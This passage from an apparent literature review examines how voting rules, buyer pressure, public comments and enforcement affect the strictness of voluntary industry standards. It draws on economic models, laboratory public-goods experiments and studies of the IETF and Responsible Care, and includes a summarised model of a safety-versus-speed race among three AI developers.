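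The threat of law seems to have the opposite effect in the voting models, where a stricter fallback often lowered the standard the leader could get. The results differ because the body that DeMarzo and colleagues modelled wants lax enforcement and the threat forces it to be stricter, whereas the leader among the seven firms wants more than the law would require and loses leverage. A credible threat therefore helps most when the industry as a whole is reluctant. It helps less, and may do harm, when most firms are willing and the law they expect is modest.

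Economists disagree about whether the threat of law is necessary. Volden and Wiseman (2015), in *Government Standards, Activists, and the Prospects for Self-Regulation*, cite theoretical work by Segerson and Miceli and by Alberini and Segerson that found meaningful self-regulation only where government would credibly step in if it failed. In their own model, the government can announce a high standard but enforce only a basic one. If customers cannot see quality and nobody investigates, the firm makes the low-quality product whatever the government announces. An activist who can pay to investigate and publish the results may change this, especially if the firm has a strong brand. The unenforceable standard gives the activist more influence, because customers value high quality more once the government has endorsed it. But the model has only one firm, so it cannot show whether activists stop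 a laggard from free-riding on the reputation of others.

Grajzl and Murrell consider whether a government should let an industry write its own rules, weighing the industry's flexibility against its greater power in bargaining with the government. Self-regulation does relatively better when the effects of a law are hard to predict, because the rules will need repeated adjustment, which they assume the industry can do more cheaply than the government.

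### Large buyers and the critical mass

Customers can impose a standard even if some suppliers and other customers object. In *Industry Self-Governance and National Security*, v. Engelhardt and Maurer model suppliers of a product with both civilian and military uses, such as artificial DNA. A large customer and a small one buy it for research. The large one has more profit to lose if a disaster leads the government to shut down the technology, so it wants stricter precautions. It announces that it will buy only from suppliers that apply the strict standard to all their customers.

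The small customer would prefer a laxer, cheaper standard. But a supplier that switches to it loses the large customer's orders and is left with only the small customer's. Its cost per unit falls, but the higher risk of a disaster raises its expected legal liability, which doesn't depend on how much it sells. If the small customer's orders don't cover this fixed cost, no supplier will switch, and the small customer has to buy under the strict standard.

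A simplified version shows how many buyers are needed. Suppose a supplier has fixed costs of $10 million a year and earns $1 a unit under the strict standard or $1.20 under the lax one. It needs to sell about 8.3 million units a year to survive on lax orders. In a market of 20 million units, if buyers with about 60 per cent of the orders commit to the strict standard, the remaining orders are too few to support even one lax supplier. In a market of 100 million units, the share needed is about 92 per cent. This share is the critical mass, and it is smaller when one supplier's fixed costs are large relative to the market.

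The customers' threat works only if suppliers depend on large customers and find it expensive to run two production lines, and if the customers can tell which suppliers cheat. If a supplier can cheaply make a strict version for one buyer and a lax version for another, each buyer gets what it wants. In a market with thousands of small buyers, no buyer is large enough to make the threat.

v. Engelhardt and Maurer present their paper as work in progress, and they argue this result from a graphical example, which shows that the outcome is possible but not how common it is. They also assume that the risk of disaster does not depend on sales, because a terrorist needs to buy only once. Heater fires do increase with sales, so the argument there rests on ordinary fixed costs. Nor does the strict buyer necessarily want enough precaution. It counts its own lost profits after a disaster but not what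 its customers would lose, and if the courts make suppliers pay for only part of the damage, the price of the product hides the rest of the risk.

A supplier's veto in a consensus body may therefore be worth very little, because the supplier's largest customer can still require by contract the standard that the supplier blocked in committee.

### Standards that are too strict

Standards can also be too strict, and incumbents may prefer them that way. According to Grajzl and Murrell, Leland (1979) showed that minimum standards can improve markets in which customers cannot judge quality for themselves, but that an industry that sets its own standards will set them too high. Fewer competitors can meet a higher standard, and those who already do can charge more. Similarly, Shaked and Sutton (1981) found that a profession that controls its own rules becomes smaller than would be best for the public.

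A new $500,000 laboratory test adds 50 cents to the cost of each heater for a company that sells a million, but $50 for a newcomer that sells 10,000. The established company may support the test even if it prevents no fires.

However, v. Engelhardt and Maurer argue that established suppliers may propose a *low* standard to keep rivals out. In their model, each supplier bears a share of the expected liability for a disaster regardless of its sales, which burdens small firms most. A stricter standard lowers the risk and therefore this fixed cost, so the market can support more suppliers. A customer that doesn't know its suppliers' costs can infer that the stricter standard is probably affordable if newcomers ask for it. The evidence is again a graphical example, with the formal proof still to come, and the paper's abstract states the result the other way round.

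Whether a standard is likely to be too weak or too strict depends largely on whether firms can sell without meeting it. If they can, a very strict standard does little to stop newcomers and mainly burdens members, so the standard is more likely to be too weak. This is especially so where the harm falls on people outside the industry, customers cannot see the difference and the government is unlikely to act. A standard is more likely to be too strict when a law, an insurer or the main buyers require compliance, and the incumbents already comply or can exempt their existing products. In that case, a veto for small firms may protect customers from higher prices. A standard can also be too strict in one respect and too weak in another, if it combines an expensive test with a temperature limit that every incumbent already meets.

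### A race between AI developers

Exit matters most where one firm's restraint gives its rivals an advantage. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) models three AI developers that compete for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Each puts five per cent of its computing power into safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. Faster capability research brings forward the date at which a developer's models surpass human scientists in every field. The developer then earns sooner and has a better chance of winning the commercial prize, but safety research has less time to reduce the danger. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out what all three stand to gain.

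A racing lab will accept a month's delay only if the delay reduces the hazard, added up over the whole period, by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π the prize's share of what the labs can gain in total. The first term is N times r because each lab counts only one Nth of the hazard it adds. The second is the value of taking the prize from a rival. With three labs, r at 0.25 per cent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the threshold is about 8.3 per cent a month, of which the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5. A common rule that binds all three labs takes the contest away and counts the full hazard, so its threshold is only 0.25 per cent.

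| Who slows down | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% at each lab | 75% |
| One lab | 0.06% at that lab, 35% at its rivals | 57% |
| All three, under a common rule | 0.06% at each lab | 6% |

Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds every lab. But restraint by one of the three labs achieves 27 per cent of the common rule's reduction in risk, not far below the third one might expect. The stronger argument against a voluntary pledge is that it would not last. Even if all three labs made it, each would gain by speeding up again, as in the treaty models. Here, a lab that breaks the pledge also improves its chance of winning the prize.

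Safety requirements have a limited effect because they do not restrict how fast labs develop capabilities. If every lab had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety, the racing labs would raise the share they spend on capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, and the risk would fall only to about 54 per cent. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, and concludes that its audits could lower the risk but would not slow the race.

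These percentages describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then chose κ to produce that split. If the full-speed risk is 25 per cent instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 per cent, no value of κ produces a race at the assumed speed. The common rule in the table also nearly halts capability research and extends the period from 18 months to 69. If the labs will accept no more than 12 months of delay, the best common rule leaves the risk at 47 per cent.

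Gan lists several other limits. Each lab chooses one research share for the whole period, so it cannot react when it sees a rival pull ahead. Labs earn nothing from customers during the period, computing power grows at the same rate whatever they do, and their payoffs leave out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. The model has no negotiations or vote, so it cannot show whether the three labs would agree on a common rule, or which of them would keep it weak. It also omits foreign developers, so a rule that binds all three labs leaves no competitor outside it.

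## Laboratory experiments on unanimity and majority voting

In the models of voting and membership, firms act on what they expect to gain. People in laboratory experiments are often more generous, at least until they feel exploited, so a decision rule may work better or worse with real people than in the models. Most of the relevant experiments use the public goods game, in which a group does best if everyone pays for a shared benefit, but each member does better by leaving the cost to the others.

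### The public goods game

In a common version of the public goods game, four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to contribute to a shared project. Each token contributed pays 0.4 tokens to every player, including the giver, so the group receives 1.6 tokens in total but the giver loses 0.6.

| Players who contribute all 20 tokens | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with |
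|---|---|---|
| None | | 20 |
| One | 8 | 28 |
| Three | 24 | 44 |
| All four | 32 | |

A costly safety standard creates a similar problem, because each heater company pays its own costs but shares the resulting public trust with its rivals. A player's contribution corresponds to how much a company does for safety, and a rule setting a minimum contribution corresponds to the standard. The game doesn't include the public, so the contribution that is best for the players could still be too low for everyone else.

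A selfish player contributes nothing, whatever the others do. Real players usually start by contributing more than half of their tokens and then cut back. Sauermann and Glassmann (2014), in *Restraining free-riders*, attribute this largely to conditional cooperators, people who contribute if others do and stop when they see others holding back. A few free-riders can therefore lower contributions in a group of mostly willing players.

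### Unanimity on the level and full participation

"Unanimity" can refer to two different rules. Under the first, the five heater companies must all agree on a temperature limit. The laggard can hold the limit at 120 °C, but any company can still leave, and the standard then binds the rest. Under the second, a full-participation condition, the draft may already set the limit at 90 °C, but it takes effect only if all five companies sign. The laggard can block this standard but not weaken it, and no company can benefit from it while staying outside.

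The condition removes the reason to free-ride. In the earlier example of ten identical companies, a company that left the full group saved $3.5 million and lost only $1 million. If its departure ends the standard, it loses all $10 million it gets from everyone's compliance, so leaving costs it a net $6.5 million.

In *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012) tested such conditions on 196 people, mostly students, who played ten rounds of the four-player game above. Before each round, the players chose whether to join a scheme that made its members contribute all 20 tokens. One set of groups needed all four players to join, and another needed only three. A third set first tried to get all four players to join and, if that failed, tried again for at least three.

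| Players needed | Share of rounds in which the scheme started | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 57% | 13.6 |
| At least three | 44% | 9.3 |
| All four, then at least three | 53% | 12.4 |

Players became less willing to join when the condition was relaxed, since each could hope to be the one left out, even though the change should have helped groups with one stubborn player to go ahead. When exactly three joined, the outsider contributed 2.5 tokens on average and ended up with 42.5, while the members ended up with 25 each. In the groups that needed only three members, players were less likely to join after such a round. The differences in how often the scheme started could be due to chance, but contributions were clearly lower where three members were always enough.

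Every player in this experiment gained from the full scheme, which paid 32 tokens instead of 20, but groups that needed all four players to join failed to start it in 43 per cent of rounds. Contributions in those rounds averaged about five tokens. A company that would lose money under a standard has a much better reason to refuse, and a full-participation condition gives it a veto. The experiment therefore supports requiring full participation in industries where every firm would gain from the standard.

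### Binding everyone to the lowest offer

A group can also let its members set the level by having each one name the minimum contribution it would accept for everyone, then making the lowest number binding on all. This gives the least willing member full control over the minimum, so it seems likely to produce a weak standard.

In the four-player game, suppose one player offers 20 tokens and the others offer five each. If each player contributes what it offered, the generous player ends with 14 tokens and the others with 29 each. If the lowest offer binds everyone, all four contribute five and end with 23. Under this second rule, the generous player loses nothing by making a high offer, because nobody has to contribute more than the least willing player.

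The rule also gives the least willing player a reason to offer more. A player who contributes one more token alone loses 0.6. But under the rule, the player with the lowest offer raises everyone's contribution by raising its own, up to the next lowest offer. Each token it adds returns 1.6, so even a selfish player gains.

Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, tested the rule on 500 students in groups of ten. In their game, each unit contributed pays 10 tokens to every player, but the cost to the giver is the square of the contribution. The fifth unit costs nine tokens and the sixth costs 11, so a selfish player stops at five. The group as a whole does best if everyone contributes 50. Each student played ten rounds under one of five rules:

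| Rule | Average number who joined | Average contribution of all ten players |
|---|---|---|
| No coalition, each player decides alone | | 12.3 |
| Members must contribute what is best for the coalition | 3.5 | 12.1 |
| Members must contribute half of that | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| The lowest offer binds those who join | 5.1 | 14.8 |
| The lowest offer binds all ten | 10 (compulsory) | 22.1 |

With compulsory membership, the lowest-offer rule nearly doubled contributions to 22.1, which is still less than half of the best level. Contributions rose over the rounds under this rule but fell when each player decided alone. Some groups reached 50, while others stayed low because a few players kept making low offers. Only ten groups played under each rule, and when Dannenberg and colleagues compared group averages, the advantage of the lowest-offer rules over individual choice was only weakly significant.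 Their regressions gave stronger evidence of this advantage.

The rule that halved the requirement attracted no more members than the full requirement did, although the theory of breadth and depth predicted about six members instead of three. Membership grew only when the members could set the minimum themselves. Dannenberg and colleagues suggest that joining is less risky in that case, because members learn how many others have joined before they make their offers. If firms behave similarly, a standards body may attract more of them by giving them a say in the draft than by publishing a lenient one.

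Members used their say over the minimum to protect themselves. Larger coalitions set minimums further below the level that would have been best for the coalition, and players were less likely to join after a round with a demanding minimum.

### One common level or a tailored package

The players in that experiment were identical. In *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) used groups of four and, in their main treatments, gave the players different endowments and different returns from the shared project. The study's 500 participants played five rounds, each with a new group. They first chose whether to join the talks, and those who did had three minutes to exchange proposals.

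Under one rule, each participant pledged its own contribution. Under another, the participants negotiated a package that could require a different contribution from each of them, and it took effect only if all of them agreed to it. The last rule bound every participant to the lowest offer. The table shows contributions as a percentage of the level that is best for the group:

| What participants negotiate | Share of players who took part (enforced) | Contributions, enforced | Contributions, not enforced |
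|---|---|---|---|
| Individual pledges | 83% | 45% | 34% |
| A tailored package | 88% | 48% | 34% |
| A common minimum | 82% | 83% | 52% |

The package rule and the common minimum both give every participant a veto, so the veto alone cannot explain the gap between 48 and 83 per cent. An unwilling participant who rejects a package leaves the group with no agreement, which is how 57 per cent of package talks ended, whereas one who makes a low offer under the common minimum leaves the group with a low minimum that the others are free to exceed.

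The packages that did pass were fairly ambitious, at 87 per cent of the best level. In a separate treatment with identical players, for whom equal shares are the obvious solution, the two rules did about equally well, at 57 and 58 per cent. So the main difficulty was dividing the burden among unequal players. Differentiated duties might win over a laggard, but they also give every firm a reason to argue for lighter duties.

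Enforcement also mattered, because without it players under the common minimum promised 78 per cent of the best level but contributed 52 per cent. A standard that relies on companies to certify themselves could well have a similar gap between what it requires and what companies do.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the players, though unequal, wanted almost the same minimum contribution. Two of them benefited from the project only until total contributions reached 300 tokens, and the other two until the total reached 340. If all four took part, the two with the lower limit wanted everybody to contribute 75 tokens, which adds up to the 300 that was also best for the group.

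Among the seven firms in the voting models, preferred levels ranged from 2 to 9. A firm that prefers 2 would not offer more just because the lowest-offer rule protects it from exploitation. The rule helps with members who hold back because they distrust the others, but not with members who prefer a weak standard. Schmidt and Ockenfels warn that requiring unanimity among 192 countries "would impede any cooperation", because some are unwilling to accept an ambitious policy. They suggest that a club of major countries should agree first, then bring in others with rewards and penalties.

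### Experiments that compare voting rules

Neither study included a majority vote, so they cannot show that unanimity is better than majority rule. In the ten-player experiment, a majority could have overruled the few players who kept making low offers and might have achieved more than 22.1.

*Coalition Formation and Voting in Public Goods Games* (Dannenberg 2012) provides the most direct comparison. Players chose whether to join a coalition, and its members then set their commitment by unanimity, a qualified majority or a simple majority. Coalitions were relatively large and made moderate efforts under unanimity, while those using majority voting made high efforts but attracted few members. Total welfare did not differ significantly between the rules because the smaller membership under majority voting offset the higher efforts.

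This result and that of Gerber and colleagues, whose groups contributed most when the rule required unanimity, can both be true because the rules governed different decisions. Gerber and colleagues required everyone to join a scheme whose level the experimenters had set. Dannenberg let players stay outside and varied only how the members chose the level. A unanimous vote on the level does not deal with free-riders the way a full-participation condition does.

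Sauermann and Glassmann's results appear to contradict the lowest-offer experiments more sharply, because their groups contributed less under unanimity. They had 344 students play 15 rounds of a four-player game in which each point contributed gave every player half a point. In some games each player was one person, and in others each was a team of three that voted on its contribution, by majority or by unanimity, until it reached a decision.

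| Who decides | Participants | Average contribution out of 20, all rounds | Rounds 1 to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 56 | 13.2 | 14.7 |
| Team of three, majority | 144 | 12.8 | 14.3 |
| Team of three, unanimity | 144 | 10.4 | 11.5 |

Each team voted only on its own contribution, and the other three teams could contribute what they liked. Contributing one more point therefore took a point from each team member and returned half a point, so a selfish member gained from a low contribution. If the vote had bound all four teams, one more point from each would still have taken a point from each member but returned two, and a selfish member would have gained from a high contribution. The teams resemble a company's directors deciding how much to spend on safety more than they resemble an industry committee writing a common standard.

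The evidence for the difference is also weak. Over all 15 rounds, a gap as large as the one between majority and unanimity teams would occur by chance about 13 times in 100 if the rule made no difference. Leaving out the last three rounds, when contributions collapsed everywhere, reduces this to about 9 in 100.

The teams' votes still show how people behave when they hold a veto. Majority teams needed an average of 1.7 ballots to reach a decision, and unanimity teams needed 5.7. Under majority rule, only the middle member's first vote clearly influenced the result. Under unanimity, the lowest first vote also mattered, and it mattered more than the highest. Sauermann and Glassmann attribute this to personality, citing psychological research that found uncooperative people tend to be more stubborn. These teams had no fallback and had to keep voting until they agreed, whereas the laggard on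 a real committee may be more patient because it likes the fallback.

In *Ex interim voting*, Fischer and Nicklisch (2006) had 300 students in groups of five name their contributions, see everyone else's, and then vote on whether to go ahead with the project. If the vote failed, contributors got their tokens back minus a one-token fee. Contributions were highest when the vote had to be unanimous, probably because any player could veto a project in which others were free-riding. But players used the veto so often that the rejections offset much of the benefit. An earlier experiment by Banks, Plott and Porter (1988) also found that unanimity raised contributions but led to too many rejections.

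A veto can therefore make members more generous and still leave the group with nothing. A standards committee faces this risk if it negotiates a complete draft and then holds a single vote on it.

### Disagreements that remain

Some results conflict even after allowing for differences in what the players voted on. Sauermann and Glassmann report that Gillet and colleagues (2009) found nearly the opposite pattern in a game about using up a shared resource. In that game, majority-rule groups depleted the resource faster than individuals did, while unanimity groups became more competitive than individuals only as the game went on. So it is unclear which rule makes a team more selfish towards outsiders.

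The experiments also conflict on whether easier terms attract members. Dannenberg found larger coalitions with moderate commitments under unanimity, which suggests they do. But in the earlier experiment with Lange and Sturm, halving the requirement attracted nobody. The most likely explanation is that players care about who sets the terms as well as how demanding they are, but no experiment here varies the two separately while keeping everything else the same.

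Group size may be more important for industry bodies. When the lowest offer bound only those who joined, about half of the players in groups of ten joined, compared with 82 per cent in groups of four. The payoffs also differed, and the groups of ten kept the same members while the groups of four changed every round, so size may not explain the difference. But a larger group is more likely to include an unwilling member, and Schmidt and Ockenfels leave the effect of group size to future research.

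### How companies differ from the players

Players who make low offers in these games are often mistaken or distrustful, and they can learn from experience. In the lowest-offer experiment with groups of ten, offers rose over the rounds. Companies, however, have unequal costs, and those costs determine what standard they want. A heater company that would have to redesign its cheapest model will ask for 120 °C again next year, because its position doesn't come from a mistake or distrust that experience could correct.

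Companies can also change what happens if they fail to agree. A laggard can stall the committee while lobbying the government not to pass a stricter law. In the laboratory, players who do not agree play the game without a binding rule, and nobody can alter that. The teams in the majority and unanimity experiment could also communicate only through their votes, so they could not try to persuade one another at length.

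Industry standards also last longer than the binding minimums in the ten-round experiments, which lapsed after one round. A player could try a high offer and withdraw it in the next round, but under unanimity, a company that regrets voting for a standard may not be able to reverse it. Companies may therefore be more cautious than the players were.

The experimenters chose the decision rules in the experiments described here. An industry usually chooses its own rules, and the companies that expect to be laggards have a say in that choice. *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems* (Dannenberg and Gallier, 2019) reviews two decades of experiments in which participants can influence the rules before they play.

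Finally, the games leave out competition for customers. A player who stays outside the scheme benefits from the members' contributions but takes nothing else from them, whereas a heater company that stays outside the standard can sell a cheaper product and win the members' customers, as can a new company entering the market. Each sale the members lose makes membership more expensive for them, so voluntary standards probably attract fewer companies than these experiments suggest, unless large buyers or insurers insist on compliance.

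## Statistical studies of committees and their members

Unlike laboratory experimenters, researchers who study real standards bodies cannot assign participants to committees at random or decide what they will want. They have to compare existing committees and companies, and adjust as best they can for other differences between them. But the companies they observe have real money at stake.

### Commercial interest and delay at the IETF

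The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the Internet's standards. Most of its early members were academic and government researchers, but by 1993 about half came from the private sector, and by 2001 more than 80 per cent did. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010) uses this change to test whether committees take longer to agree when their members have more to gain from a particular design.

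The IETF decides by "rough consensus". Anyone can submit a draft to a working group, which debates it at meetings and on an email list. The IETF has no formal definition of rough consensus, but participants describe it as the dominant view of the group, with support from well over 51 per cent of active members. The chair decides whether the group has reached it and issues a last call for comments. A steering group of about twenty experienced members then reviews the draft, issues another last call to the whole organisation, and can send objections back to the working group. No company has a formal veto, but each has several chances to object. A draft expires after six months without revision.

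Simcoe measured commercial interest as the share of email domains on each working group's list that belonged to .com or .net organisations in the year before a draft arrived. He calls this the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

A group with many commercial members may also be working on harder technology, which would slow it down anyway. To test this explanation, Simcoe compared standards with the informational and experimental documents that the same groups publish. These go through the same review but do not carry the IETF's endorsement, so companies have little reason to fight over them. If harder technology were the only cause of the delay, both kinds of document should have taken longer as the commercial share rose. Standards did take longer, but the other documents showed little or no change.

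The data cover 3,521 drafts that working groups received between 1993 and 2003. A proposed standard took 774 days on average from first submission to final revision, and the other published documents took 595. In the main estimate, each percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the other documents. Commercial participation grew by about 30 points, which implies a delay of roughly eight months. The estimate changes with the method:

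| Comparison | Extra days per percentage point |
|---|---|
| Standards and other documents | 7.8 |
| The same, using only documents with similar characteristics | 6.8 |
| The same, within each working group | 5.4 |
| Corrected for drafts that changed from one kind to the other | 12.3 |
| Standards alone | 4.2 |

The correction matters because authors who meet strong opposition can give up on a standard and publish the text as an informational document instead. One protocol, which helps devices on a local network find each other by name, went through 48 revisions as a proposed standard before the IETF published it as informational. An opponent who cannot stop a text from being published may therefore still be able to keep it from becoming a standard. Simcoe identified what authors had originally intended by counting words such as "must" and "should" in the first draft, because the IETF gives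 these words a formal meaning only in standards.

Another difficulty is that the main analysis leaves out drafts that expired and a few that were still unfinished, which together make up about 40 per cent of the revised drafts. Simcoe found a similar pattern when he included them, but he had to assume that each would eventually have been published. The expired drafts may be the most interesting cases for the question of a laggard veto, since IETF participants told him that they are often failed standards.

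Two further results suggest that the delay comes from bargaining. The gap between standards and other documents was about five months wider when an author came from a university or non-profit organisation. Simcoe's explanation is that these authors have fewer things to offer an opponent, such as a patent licence or support on another committee. Commercial participation caused more delay in fast-moving areas such as applications than in the basic protocols, which were largely settled before companies arrived.

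Simcoe measured delay, but a late standard is not necessarily weak. In his model, some delay is useful because proposals improve while the committee waits. Delay becomes excessive only when members have a private stake in the outcome and lose something by conceding. Unlike the war-of-attrition model, his lets members win over opponents with concessions. Conflict can also improve the design the committee adopts, as long as the concessions do not damage it.

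The study also cannot show what effect a different rule would have had, because every group in it used rough consensus. Simcoe's word count is close to a measure of stringency, but he used it only to predict how a draft would be published. Comparing the number of "musts" in the first and final versions of each draft could show whether commercial groups soften their wording as well as taking longer.

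### Voting thresholds and the rules that accompany them

*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) compares the voting rules of 59 bodies, nearly all of them in electronics, telecommunications and information technology. Of these, 34 per cent approved standards by majority vote, 27 per cent by a supermajority and 13 per cent by consensus. The paper has no information on the rest. Only a little over half of the bodies with a known rule therefore required more than a majority.

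Chiao and colleagues studied whether standards bodies that favour the owners of a technology demand less of them. They scored the bodies by giving one point each for majority voting, admitting only companies, being a special interest group and being founded after 1995. A high score meant that a body favoured technology owners over users. They then looked at whether each body required owners to license their patents on reasonable terms or free of charge, and whether it required them to submit disputes to a binding process.

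Bodies with higher scores tended to make weaker demands, with a correlation of −0.53. Bodies that required free licences scored 0.6 on average, compared with 1.6 for the others. Bodies that used consensus or a supermajority also tended to demand more than those that used majority voting, although some of the individual differences were not statistically significant.

This seems to contradict the laggard veto, because patent owners lose the most from strict licensing rules and consensus should make it easier for them to keep those rules weak. But the bodies that used consensus were also much older than most of the others, and older bodies may have strict licensing rules for unrelated reasons.

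Companies also choose which standards body to take their technology to. In the theory that Chiao and colleagues were testing, a company with an unconvincing product needs the endorsement of a demanding body and makes concessions to get it, while a company with an excellent product can go to a friendlier body and concede less. Consensus voting and strict licensing would then occur together because both make an endorsement credible, even if neither causes the other. By the same reasoning, a little-known heater company might prefer a demanding safety body, while a famous brand could do without one.

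The evidence is a correlation among 59 bodies, based on the rules in force in October 2002. It concerns licences and disputes, and a body with strict patent rules can still set lax safety requirements for products.

Simcoe (2013) reports in *Governing the Anti-commons* that ISO, IEC and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC relaxed their definition of consensus from unanimity to a two-thirds supermajority. They did so under pressure from consortia, which had fewer procedures and were taking over much of the work in information technology. The IEC reported an average development time of 87 months in 1991, and by 1999 it claimed to finish a fifth of its standards in under three years. The new threshold may have contributed little to this improvement, because the IEC had also simplified other procedures. Simcoe does not estimate the threshold's effect on speed or on what the standards required.

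His paper also cites a study by Weiss and Sirbu (1990) of an Ethernet standard, in which only 71 of the 245 companies that made compatible products attended committee meetings. A voting threshold applies only to the companies that attend, and the least willing company in the industry may not be among them. Some smaller consortia restrict the vote further, to founders or paying members.

### What public comments change

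Even a laggard with no vote can weaken a standard by persuading the committee to soften the draft before voting on it. Most bodies that write sustainability standards, which cover matters such as pollution and working conditions, invite public comment on their drafts. Supporters expect wide consultation to make standards stricter, because it brings in more knowledge and offsets the influence of powerful companies. Critics expect it to produce lowest-common-denominator compromises.

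Van der Ven (2022), in *Effects of stakeholder input on voluntary sustainability standards*, tested these claims on 7,945 comments about eight standards for products ranging from farmed trout to jewellery. Two research assistants recorded who sent each comment and what the sender asked for. They classed a comment as weakening if the sender asked for something that would make compliance easier or complained that the standard was too demanding.

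The assistants then checked the next version of the standard and counted a comment as successful if the section it referred to had changed and the new text matched the comment's wording or kept its full meaning. Both assistants coded a sample of 794 comments, and their agreement was 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| What the comment asked for | Comments | Followed by a matching change | Share |
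|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken the standard | 845 | 240 | 28.4% |
| Clarify it | 1,799 | 256 | 14.2% |
| Strengthen it | 519 | 42 | 8.1% |

Successful requests to weaken a standard outnumbered successful requests to strengthen one by almost six to one. This was partly because more people asked for weaker standards, but mostly because those requests succeeded three and a half times as often.

Van der Ven also compared weakening comments with all others in a regression that controlled for the type of sender. His estimate implies that the odds of a matching change were about eight times higher for weakening comments than for other comments. That number exaggerates the advantage because the other comments include some 3,200 that approved of the text and asked for no change. The direct comparison with strengthening comments is more informative.

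Companies and their associations sent two-thirds of the comments whose senders could be identified, yet comments from companies were less likely than others to be followed by a change. This result is hard to interpret because more than half of the companies' comments only expressed approval. Companies had better chances when they asked for a weaker standard. Nongovernmental organisations asked for weaker standards about as often as companies did, in 9.4 per cent of their comments compared with 9.0 per cent. They asked for stricter rules more often, in 14.4 per cent of their comments compared with 5.1 per cent of the companies'.

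Small and medium-sized companies were more successful than van der Ven had expected. About half of their successful comments weakened a standard, and only 2 per cent strengthened one. Some of these companies may be laggards in the usual sense, but others may be unable to afford the paperwork that a large competitor handles easily.

One standard for farms supplied 6,844 of the 7,945 comments, so the totals mostly describe a single consultation. But the main pattern is broader, since requests to weaken the standard were the type most often followed by a change at five of the six bodies in the study. A larger problem is that the study counts every comment equally. Removing a duplicate form counts as much as removing a limit on pesticides, and if twenty people ask for the same change, each request can count as a success.

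The farm consultation began with a new draft, and a committee can soften a draft and still publish a stricter standard than the one it replaces. Suppose the heater companies have a limit of 120 °C, propose lowering it to 80 °C, and settle on 90 °C after complaints. By van der Ven's method, the complaints weakened the standard, although the new limit is 30 degrees stricter than the old one. To tell whether consultation weakens standards over time, researchers would have to compare successive published editions.

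The study supports the critics' claim that consultation tends to soften drafts, but it does not show that a veto was responsible. Van der Ven suggests that standards bodies may accept weakening comments because an easier standard attracts more companies. In that case, laggards' power comes from the threat not to adopt the standard. His categories do not separate the comments of leaders from those of laggards, and he recommends that future research do so.

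### Who joins a programme without sanctions

Companies that stay away limit what a standard can achieve, but the wrong companies can also undermine it by joining. Suppose a chemical association offers a badge for responsible conduct. The badge is worth $3 million to a heavy polluter, which badly needs a better reputation, and $1 million to a clean company. Meeting the programme's requirements would cost the polluter $5 million and the clean company $500,000.

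If the association checks compliance and expels offenders, the polluter stays out because joining would lose it $2 million, while the clean company gains $500,000 by joining. If nobody checks, the polluter can join, ignore the requirements and gain the full $3 million. Customers may then notice that they learn little from the badge. Once the badge is worth less to clean companies than membership costs, they have no reason to stay, a problem economists call adverse selection.

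The best-known evidence comes from Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry's trade association launched in 1988, after the Bhopal disaster in India damaged the industry's reputation. Members promised to follow codes of conduct on safety and pollution, but for many years the programme had neither outside checks nor explicit penalties. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies and found no sign that members reduced their pollution faster; if anything, they improved more slowly.

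In *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, Lenox and Nash (2003) studied which companies joined four self-regulation programmes. More polluting chemical companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. A forestry programme whose association was willing to expel members did not disproportionately attract the worst performers. But with only four programmes, the effect of the threat of expulsion is hard to separate from the effects of other differences between the industries.

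A simple comparison of members and non-members cannot show whether a programme makes companies perform worse or attracts companies that already perform badly. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to separate these explanations by using the characteristics of other firms in the industry to predict which companies would join. They estimate that between 1988 and 2001 membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. This estimate is valid only if those characteristics affect a plant's pollution solely through the decision to join.

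The association began requiring certification by outside auditors in the mid-2000s, after the period these studies cover, so their results do not apply to the later programme. In the example, an effective audit would remove the polluter's $3 million gain from joining without complying. But the auditors certify a company's management system (its procedures for handling safety and pollution), and a company can have good procedures and still pollute heavily. Certification therefore made the checking stricter without necessarily raising the performance that the programme required.

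Adverse selection can also affect later votes. If four of an association's ten members joined because nobody checked compliance, they can block a two-thirds vote to introduce audits. The chemical association did introduce audits, so poor performers do not always prevent reform, even when they are well represented.

### Separating the voting rule from everything else

None of these studies isolates the effect of a voting rule on stringency. The IETF groups all used the same rule, and the comparison of 59 bodies measured licensing terms. The research on public comments and on Responsible Care did not compare voting rules.

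Researchers could use the change from unanimity to two-thirds at ISO and IEC to test whether consensus rules affect stringency. They could score successive editions of the same safety standards for coverage, level, wording and compliance checks, and see whether the standards tightened more after the change than those of a body that kept its old rule. Any difference might not be due to the rule change alone, because the competition that led ISO and IEC to relax their rule may also have changed what their members wanted.

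Counting how many proposals pass before and after such a change would not be enough to measure its effect on stringency. When a single objector can no longer stop a draft, leaders have reason to propose stricter ones, and some of these will fail. The share of proposals that pass could stay the same or fall while the published standards become stricter.

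## Ballot records: website certificates and furniture that tips over

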